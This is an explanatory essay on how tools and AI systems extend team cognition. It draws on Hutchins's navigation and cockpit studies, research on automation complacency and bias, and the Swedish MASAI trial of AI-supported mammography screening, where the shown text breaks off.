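# When AI tools extend what a team can track and decide, and when they fail to

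## What it means for a tool to extend a team's thinking

Teams do much of their remembering, calculating and deciding with the help of objects. A hospital ward tracks its patients on charts and a whiteboard, an airline crew works through checklists, and a surgical team counts swabs against a written tally. Three bodies of research examine how such objects, and other people, contribute to thinking. *Distributed cognition* is the view that a system of people and objects can remember, compute and decide, and that researchers should study these activities in the system as a whole. The *extended mind* is the philosophical thesis that an outside object can be part of a person's thinking when the person uses it in the right way. *Transactive memory* is a term from social psychology for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets each member rely on what the others remember.

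The founding work in all three dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when the tools studied were mostly paper, instruments and simple displays. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical images, listen to emergency calls, summarise discussions and propose diagnoses. Some are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. AI systems behave partly like instruments and partly like colleagues, so the older ideas need some adjusting to fit them.

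### A navy team fixes its position

The standard example of distributed cognition comes from the bridge of a US Navy ship. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins sailed with the ship's navigation team and described its work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). One sailor can track the ship's position in open water, but close to shore, where a mistake can put the ship aground, the navy splits the job among several people, who repeat it every few minutes.

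A plotter works at the ship's chart. A recorder stands beside the plotter with a logbook and a telephone line to two sailors outside, one on each side of the ship. The plotter picks three landmarks on the chart that the sailors should be able to see, such as a lighthouse, a water tower and the end of a pier, and the recorder passes the names on. Each sailor finds a landmark through a telescopic sight mounted on a compass, waits for the recorder's signal, and reads off the direction in degrees. The recorder writes each bearing in the log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the arm of a protractor to that angle, lays it against the landmark on the chart and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on that line. A second line crosses the first to give a position, and a third line checks it. If all the bearings are good, the three lines make a very small triangle. A large triangle means that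 somebody has misread, misheard or misdrawn something. The plotter then uses course and speed to work out where the ship should be at the next fix, and picks landmarks for it.

Nobody in this team computes the ship's position alone. A sailor outside, who does not see the chart, sights a lighthouse through a telescope and reads off a number. Someone enters the number in a log, and the plotter, who need not see the lighthouse, draws it as a pencil line on the chart. The protractor and the printed chart take care of much of the difficult geometry, so each person has only to line something up, read a scale or write. Hutchins argued that a full account of what every sailor knows would still leave out the computation, because it takes place across all of them and their instruments. He also recorded a day when the main compass failed on the way into harbour. The team had to correct each bearing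 by hand, and after many position fixes it had settled into a way of sharing the arithmetic that no one had designed. Hutchins later studied how an airline crew and its instruments together keep track of landing speeds.

### A notebook, and whether it is part of a mind

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) made a bolder claim about a single person. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too.

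Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, since the entry does for him what memory does for her. A critic may object that Otto believed only that the notebook held the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by her beliefs about her own memory, and that explaining Otto's walk by his beliefs about the notebook is just as unnecessary.

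Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook is a clear case because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry earlier, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers call this fourth condition arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

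*Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the thesis, uses the first three conditions and explains that endorsing information means the person should not usually scrutinise it critically and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. Clark excludes Google on a mobile phone on this test. Other people usually fail it too, though Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto.

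*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, an article on advanced learners, places the two ideas at different levels. Extended-mind theorists ask when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while researchers on distributed cognition study how people, artefacts and established practices coordinate the work. One can therefore study what the bearing log does for the ship without claiming that it is part of the recorder's mind.

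The best-known objection to the thesis is that a thing can interact closely with a process without being part of it. The heart and blood vessels affect what the kidneys do, for example, but filtration happens only in the kidneys. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa joke that Clark would say the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they attribute the thesis to two mistakes: its defenders confuse being coupled to a cognitive process with being part of one, and they pay too little attention to what makes a process cognitive.

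A defender can reply to the joke that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. Clark and Chalmers base their case on the notebook's role in the larger system, not on mere contact. The harder question is whether the notebook does the same job as memory. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark addresses two reasons Adams and Aizawa give for saying no. One is that ink marks depend on convention for their meaning and brain states do not. Clark replies that people also think with conventional symbols inside their heads, as when they picture the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. He also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back later. Hardly anyone would deny that this store was part of a Martian's memory.

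The other reason is that human memory shows lawful patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list, which nobody expects to find across notebooks, tattoos and card files. Clark suspects that the processes inside the skull are also varied, and leaves it to research to determine whether one science can cover them all. This reply leaves the thesis possible but doesn't establish it. Otto's notebook stores and returns an address as memory does, but it behaves very differently in detail, and the two sides disagree about how much of that detail should count.

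Whether a tool like Otto's notebook is part of thought or only an aid to it matters little to someone deciding whether to give a team a new tool. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of people playing Tetris, a computer game in which falling shapes have to fit into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and they get the answer sooner whether or not the button press counts as part of their thinking. In the same way, an experimenter can measure how a team does with a tool, how it does without it, and how the tool does alone, without deciding whether the tool is part of the team's thinking.

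Some questions do depend on that verdict. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a one-page research outline, proposes to settle the boundary by experiment. Researchers would alter a model's memory or context and see whether people's reasoning changes, then alter people's goals and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Influence in both directions would support treating person and model as one system. A tool could pass such a test and still make its users worse at their work, so its effect on performance needs to be assessed separately.

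### When one member is a language model

Much of what a team member needs to know is in other people's heads. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) summarises the theory of transactive memory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues introduced in 1985. According to the theory, people keep track of what they know and where to find the rest, such as in a book or file. In a group, they also learn and remember who is good at what, so they can go to the right person when they need something. When this works well, members specialise, trust one another's expertise and divide tasks easily.

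A nurse does not need to remember how two drugs interact if she knows the pharmacist does. The pharmacist, in turn, knows to ask her how the patient was at breakfast. This arrangement fails if either is wrong about what the other knows, or if one of them doesn't mention something only they have seen. Psychologists study the second failure with *hidden profile* tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

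Such a directory is harder to draw up for a language model. Colleagues can guess a good deal about a pharmacist's knowledge from the job title, but a language model will answer questions on almost any subject, so the subject is a poor guide to where it will fail. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, 11 of them daily or nearly so, and found that they had worked out roughly when to trust it. They trusted it to improve the wording of a text whose content they had already settled, but distrusted it on quotations and on facts that were new to them. They still treated it as an expert, but they checked what it told them, which they did not do with senior colleagues. One woman said she would simply accept what her supervisor told her.

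Knowledge was also mostly one-sided. Interviewees knew something of what the AI could do, but the AI had only what they had told it about their expertise in the current conversation, and lost that when they started another. It did not select people to question based on their expertise. These findings may soon be out of date because some assistants now keep notes between conversations, and Meske and colleagues do not report which versions their interviewees used. Interviews also cannot establish whether people check as often as they say they do.

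Work at Microsoft Research has moved on to AI agents that carry out longer stretches of a project. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that the people and agents in such a team need to know who knows what, who can do what, and whom to rely on under which conditions. From March to June 2026 they followed a small team working with large-scale biological data. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time, and one question drew different answers from three members, revealing a hidden disagreement. The team also found that judging an agent's work could take several specialists, each competent to check part of it.

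Members of a second team, doing machine-learning research, reported that agents increased the volume of code and analysis and widened the gap between what the team had produced and what any one member understood. The two studies had four and seven participants, and their researchers call the cases illustrative. The cases show plausible ways for shared knowledge to grow or shrink, but do not establish how common either is.

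People in conversation often check that they understand each other without noticing that they do it. They ask what the other meant, acknowledge an answer, or repeat it back, as the recorder on the ship does with a bearing. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others in which language models did this less than humans and appeared to presume a shared understanding. Newer models may differ, but if a tool still behaves this way, a team can finish a smooth exchange without finding out whether everyone understood the same thing.

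### Objects that interpret

Charts and gauges also contain interpretation, since a cartographer decided which rocks to show and an engineer decided where the red zone on a dial begins. But those decisions stay the same from one use to the next, so the crew can learn them. An AI tool makes a new interpretation for every case. The crew work out what a pressure gauge's reading means, whereas an AI tool may state the meaning itself, such as that a scan shows a stroke, a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, or a team agreed to postpone a launch. The steps in between, where a colleague on the ship might have caught a mistake, are often missing or hard to follow.

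*The extended hollowed mind*, an article on learning with AI, draws its main distinction between retrieval or routine procedure, which search engines and calculators take over, and the reasoning that puts information together. Language models can do that reasoning directly, and they write well whether or not they are right. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* links this fluency to the risk that people accept coherent and plausible text without evaluating it enough. One person Meske and colleagues interviewed complained that the AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". On the ship, a misread bearing tends to show up as a large triangle, whereas a false sentence in a good summary looks like the sentences around it. A tool that outputs only a risk score has no prose to mislead anyone, but a mistaken score also looks the same as a sound one.

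*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, typically because it has been reliable. *Automation bias* means following an automated cue over other available evidence, either by acting on a wrong cue or by missing something the machine did not flag. A doctor who stops looking properly at scans the machine passes as normal is complacent. If the doctor does look, sees a shadow, and dismisses it because the machine marked nothing, that is automation bias. The two often occur together, and a team may not be able to distinguish them by error count alone.

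People can also be too suspicious and reject good advice. *Calibrated reliance* means accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Deskilling* is a slower kind of harm, in which people who have worked with a tool for a while become less able to do the work without it. It can go unnoticed as long as they keep using the tool.

*Augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone, while *synergy* requires them to do better than the AI alone as well. In an invented example, a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, an AI system alone gets 85, and the doctor using the system gets 80. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the system makes fewer mistakes without the doctor. Comparing only the doctor's results with and without the system would show the improvement but not the lack of synergy.

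Synergy depends on the partners failing on different cases, so that each can correct the other's errors. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Andy Clark's description of hybrid processes whose inner and outer parts are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated". When doctor and machine disagree, someone must also judge which of them is right. In detection work, the choice of measure matters too. *Sensitivity*, the share of true cases, such as cancers, that a person or system detects, can rise simply because everyone flags more patients, including healthy ones.

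### Automatic trust and a fallible tool

Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he accepts what he reads in it without questioning it. Researchers on automation warn about this same habit, which is complacent when the tool is often wrong.

*Shifting boundaries, extended minds* treats trust as a crucial condition of extension. It recalls the philosopher Kim Sterelny's worry, which predates language models, that an enemy could slip false entries into Otto's notebook. Sterelny later softened some of his doubts about the notebook, but an AI tool can produce false entries in ordinary use, without an enemy. Otto's easy trust is also more reasonable than it looks because he vetted each entry when he wrote it down, whereas someone reading a new diagnosis from a machine has not vetted it. This difference makes the fourth condition, prior endorsement, important for AI tools, though Clark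 and Chalmers thought it arguable. The people whom Meske and colleagues interviewed seem to have followed this condition without knowing the theory, since they relied on the AI most where they had approved the content beforehand.

Thinking may not require automatic trust. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man named Dotto who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always correct. It would be odd to conclude that his memory for names lies outside his mind because he distrusts it. Perhaps a tool that its user checks can likewise be part of the user's thinking.

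In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark describes building hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources as basic to human nature. He sees this as a reason to think differently about both the threats and the promises of AI. His view counts against treating reliance on a machine as a fault in itself, but a ward or a cockpit crew cannot work out from it alone how closely to check a particular machine.

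In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model, rather than a person, can have an extended memory. In December 2023, they tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a store of 58 publications by Clark. For each question, a separate program found passages close to it in meaning and gave them to the model. They concluded that the model did not qualify as an extended system, because the program started every search, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. They did not all agree on how much that difference matters.

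Smart and colleagues leave automatic endorsement aside, but two of their points are relevant to it. If Inga looked something up in a notebook but relied on her own memory instead, the notebook would not be part of her belief. A tool therefore doesn't extend anyone's thinking if everyone ignores its output. They also argue that being able to get the answer another way does not matter. A person who does a multiplication on paper extends her thinking even if she could have done it in her head. The same should be true of a doctor who uses a machine to read a scan she could read unaided, and she needs that ability to check the machine.

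The ship's team shows that checking can be part of the routine. A third bearing tests the first two, and the plotter can compare each new fix with the position predicted from course and speed. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require suspecting anyone of a mistake. With an AI tool, the obvious check is often to redo the work by reading the whole scan or listening to the whole call. Doing this every time may improve accuracy but saves no effort, while a team that never does it will pass on the tool's mistakes. How well a team does between these extremes depends largely on whether the tool gives people something quicker to check, and on whether they still check it after several hundred correct answers in a row.

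## Airline cockpits: shared memory for landing speeds, and crews who stop checking

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) describes how two pilots keep track of their landing speeds with a printed card and markers on a dial, and how easily each can check the other. In the same decade, psychologists working with NASA gave people a computer that monitored the instruments for them. People with this help missed problems that people without it nearly always caught.

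### How a crew sets its landing speeds

Hutchins has a commercial pilot's certificate and has watched more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. His account follows the procedures for the MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

A wing shaped for fast flight does not produce enough lift at low speed. Before landing, the crew extend panels called slats and flaps from the front and back edges of the wing, which enlarge it and let the plane fly more slowly. They do this in stages, and each setting has its own minimum safe speed. Below that speed, the plane comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift that is very dangerous near the ground. The crew can't extend everything early because fast air puts heavy loads on the flaps. They have to match each setting to the plane's speed as it slows, then land at the right speed for the last setting. All these speeds depend on the plane's weight, so the crew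 can't memorize a single set.

One pilot flies the plane while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew have relatively little to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight on the fuel panel and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The booklet usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 knots with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot puts the card where both can see it, reads the speeds aloud, and sets four small markers, called speed bugs, on the edge of an airspeed dial to match. The flying pilot repeats the numbers and sets the bugs on a second dial.

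As the plane slows, the needle moves round the dial towards the first bug. The flying pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks that the speed suits it before moving the handle. They only have to see where the needle is relative to the bugs and know which setting goes with each bug, so neither needs to recall a speed or even read one.

An orange bug inside the dial marks the target speed for the final approach. Its base covers about ten knots of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target. The pilot who is not flying must call out any larger deviation, and can spot one without doing any subtraction. Nobody designed the bug for this purpose. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that they did not give the width of the base. The draughtsmen had made it wide enough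 to find easily and narrow enough to cover only one large mark on the scale.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. The crews' use of the orange bug is a small example of helpful variation.

Hutchins thinks speed bugs replace remembering with a different, easier task, so he considers it a mistake to call them a memory aid, as people commonly do. The pilots' own memories are unchanged. In his view, the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, the card and the dials, remembers the speeds. The crew can also set the bugs early, while they have time, and use them later when they are busy. The bugs stay in place through interruptions that could make a pilot forget speeds memorised half an hour before landing.

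### Why the crew can catch a slip

Once the crew have finished, the same speeds are on the card and on both dials. Each pilot has also heard or spoken them and may remember some. The crew compare these copies several times. On the final approach, one pilot reads out the checklist item for the flight instruments and bugs. Each pilot then checks that the bugs on the two dials match each other and the card, and confirms this aloud. The exchange takes a few seconds.

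The card also shows the weight it applies to, and it usually sits a few inches below the panel that displays the plane's weight. If one pilot opened the booklet to the wrong page, the other can catch the mistake by comparing the card with the panel. If the pilots kept the speeds only in their heads, they could compare their recollections but would have nothing to check them against.

The division of labour adds another check. The flying pilot calls for the flaps and the other pilot moves the handle, so two people consider the speed before the wing changes shape. Hutchins thinks this arrangement was originally meant to let the flying pilot keep both hands on the controls. On the final approach, the flying pilot has many things to look at, so the other pilot watches the airspeed and reports it aloud.

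The checks are better at catching a wrongly set speed bug than a wrong weight. A bug set to 173 knots instead of 137 will disagree with the card and the other dial, but if the weight on the fuel panel is wrong, the card and both dials will agree on the wrong speeds. Hutchins described the procedure but did not count how often it caught an error. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but he notes that crews do sometimes miss such items, and that some of these cases have made headlines.

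The airline requires certain checks, and pilots can add others, such as rechecking the plane's weight. Hutchins suggests that how many they add may depend on how much time they have and whether they feel things are going well. If so, pilots could check less after a long run of uneventful flights, without anyone deciding that they should.

### The work that automation leaves to people

When Hutchins wrote, some cockpits already had a computer that could display the landing speeds. In a later report for NASA, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, he observed that all modern flight decks are easy to use when everything goes right, but automated ones allow new kinds of problems when something goes wrong.

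In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why this might happen. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

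When taking over from a machine, an experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only been watching the machine may perform like a beginner. Yet the machine usually hands over control because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

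Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge argued that people build it by acting on a process and seeing what happens. She reported concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in suddenly cannot.

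Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happened there. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

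Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty in checking the machine's decisions. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear how it could be good enough to approve one. She called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

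Later evidence supports her on knowledge more clearly than on physical skill. In a simulator test of 16 airline pilots, reported by Inside Science, testers switched off parts of the automation, introduced failures, and asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' hand-flying had held up well, but they needed practice at mental skills, such as keeping track of where the plane was and where it should go next. But *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft do lose manual flying skills, and that dependence on automation leads them to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly.

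### How experimenters found complacency

Incident reviews cannot easily show that automation made a crew less watchful, because nobody knows what the same crew would have noticed without it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this idea in an experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

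For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with changing automation. When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation was constant. They missed failures only when other tasks competed for their attention.

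Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how it affects performance. Some of the automation that performed at a constant level was poor throughout, so trust in an excellent machine is probably not the whole explanation. People may also check less when a machine's behaviour stops changing.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their plane passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another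 six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown the error. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They handled about 11 more events correctly on the 88 where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. To judge whether the aid was worth having, an airline would need to know which events were missed as well as the total, because a few serious failures can outweigh many small successes.

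*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found the same kinds of error in professional pilots who flew a simulator alone. The pilots were used to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters sent them a false engine-fire message. Pilots said they would want more evidence than the message before shutting down an engine, but in the simulator they shut it down with no other sign of fire. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A pilot's own account is therefore weak evidence of how carefully the pilot checked. In another simulation reported by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with an automated checklist wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one.

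### Why a second person did not help

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person would also catch the aid's mistakes. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the student acting as pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

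On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in a pair made no significant difference to either figure. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on two-person crews and solo performers, also reports that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss events that the automation did not point out. Two-person crews of professional pilots made such errors too in a companion simulation at NASA, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

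Skitka had considered reasons to expect either result. People often try harder when someone else is present, but they also tend to try less hard when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. In one earlier experiment, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and the groups made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen. Social loafing may explain why the pairs did no better, but Skitka's experiment did not show that it was the cause. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and both members of a pair relied on the same aid, so when it gave no alert, neither had a reason to look at the gauges.

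In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events (correlation 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). Perhaps people share responsibility with a machine much as they do with a colleague. If so, each member of a pair may have left some of the watching to the partner and some to the aid.

The pairs also had no procedure like the one for landing speeds, in which airline pilots compare particular objects at set moments and each says aloud what he or she found. The students knew they were both responsible for watching, but nobody had told them who should look at which gauge or when. The experiment is good evidence that adding a second person is not enough, but much weaker evidence about a crew with a well-designed cross-check.

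Skitka also told some participants that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and half saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Neither measure significantly reduced the errors. The word appeared next to both correct and incorrect instructions, so it didn't help participants tell which ones to check.

Teaching people about the two kinds of error worked better. Students who received this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not reduce the number of events they missed, probably because an instruction gives a trained person something to check, while only someone already watching the gauges will see an unannounced event.

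*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since training reduced the bias but the trained students still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions.

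### Whether complacency is a fault

In 2000, the researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in the system's design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their objection.

Their objection rests on a good argument. Nobody can watch everything, so an operator has to decide how often to look at each display. A look is worth taking when the chance that it will reveal a problem, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than the expected harm from looking away from something else. More reliable automation lowers that chance, so a sensible operator looks less often. In Skitka's task, a gauge stayed in its danger zone for ten seconds unless someone responded. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss about half of the unannounced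 problems, but she might still be dividing her attention well if the steering needed the rest of it. A missed problem therefore does not prove complacency unless we know how often the person should have looked.

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives this argument some support, because people missed failures only when they had other work to do. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) adds further support with a computer simulation of human performance, built as a network of simple units. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the influence of changing reliability, and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator. People may arrive at the same behaviour in another way, but because a network of this kind can hardly be lazy or smug, the model makes it harder to infer a character flaw from the behaviour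 alone.

Skitka's figures are hard to explain entirely as a sensible division of attention. Students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they thought they had more reason to check than they did. They didn't noticeably use the attention they saved, either, since they steered no better than students without the aid and found the task just as difficult. When the aid gave an instruction, they knew exactly when to look and what to look at, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. But the students were working for course credit, so they had little to lose, and they may have valued their own effort more than the experimenters did.

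Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain in more detail why people follow wrong instructions from an automated aid. Some do not check all the relevant information. Others check it, see that it contradicts the aid, and discount it. Others look at the contradicting information without taking it in, so records of where people look will overstate how much they check. People who skip checks may be saving time for other work, but those in the other two groups have already spent that time.

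Pilots' attitudes may still matter. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Experience of failure has a more dependable effect. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures influenced people more strongly than its successes. But Bainbridge had warned that operators would stop trusting a machine if designers deliberately made it fail more often. She also cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in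 each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator.

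## Breast cancer screening: an AI that sorts mammograms and marks them

In many European countries, two radiologists examine every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because one may see a cancer that the other misses. Almost all the women are healthy, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong, and many countries are short of radiologists. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist and marked suspicious areas on some of them. The radiologists found more cancers while doing far fewer readings. But in test-room experiments, even experienced radiologists did much worse on cases that an AI got wrong.

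### What a second reader adds

Each reader either clears a woman or recalls her for further tests. In Norway, neither reader knows the other's conclusion, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader sees the first one's assessment. Two radiologists can also decide a difficult case together at a consensus meeting.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured the benefit of a second reader in 99,013 mammograms from 2013 to 2015. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, but also false recalls from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. A programme can limit false recalls by having someone arbitrate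 when the readers disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an English analysis in which two readers with arbitration found more cancers than one reader would have, and recalled fewer women.

A second reader who doesn't know the first reader's decision provides an independent check, like the third bearing on Hutchins's ship. Knowing the decision lets the second reader concentrate on the doubtful points, but it may also sway their judgment. European guidance used to recommend withholding the first reader's decision from the second, and now recommends this only for research.

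### How the Swedish trial used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran within Sweden's national screening programme and enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women. The AI, Transpara 1.7.0, was made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations.

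The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and soft-tissue masses on the image. The researchers switched the marks off for lower scores to avoid distracting the radiologists and causing false alarms.

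| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

These figures are for the AI group in the first analysis and exclude 306 women whose mammograms the AI failed to score. Almost all second readings were for the 7% of women with a score of 10. The radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of these women, and in about one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7.

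Readers first examined the image without marks, then with them. But they could see the risk score throughout, so they knew whether the AI had rated a woman high or low risk before they formed an opinion. Lång and colleagues did this on purpose, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was likely.

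The AI also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. The researchers told readers to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Readers recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, more than 60% of those flagged, so they were evidently willing to overrule the AI's strongest warning.

### More cancers from fewer readings

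The first analysis was a safety check, because removing most of the second readings might have caused radiologists to miss some cancers. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. False alarms were equally common in both groups, at 1.5% of women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings and the other group 83,231, a reduction of 44.3%. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but estimated that the reduction would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

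A second analysis covered all the women in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44.2% less reading. The difference in detection was clearly significant, since chance alone would produce one at least as large in only about 2 of 1,000 trials.

Finding more cancers at screening is reassuring only if the number that appear afterwards does not rise. Cancers that appear between two screening rounds, called interval cancers, generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. In earlier studies, 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The trial therefore mainly tested whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group.

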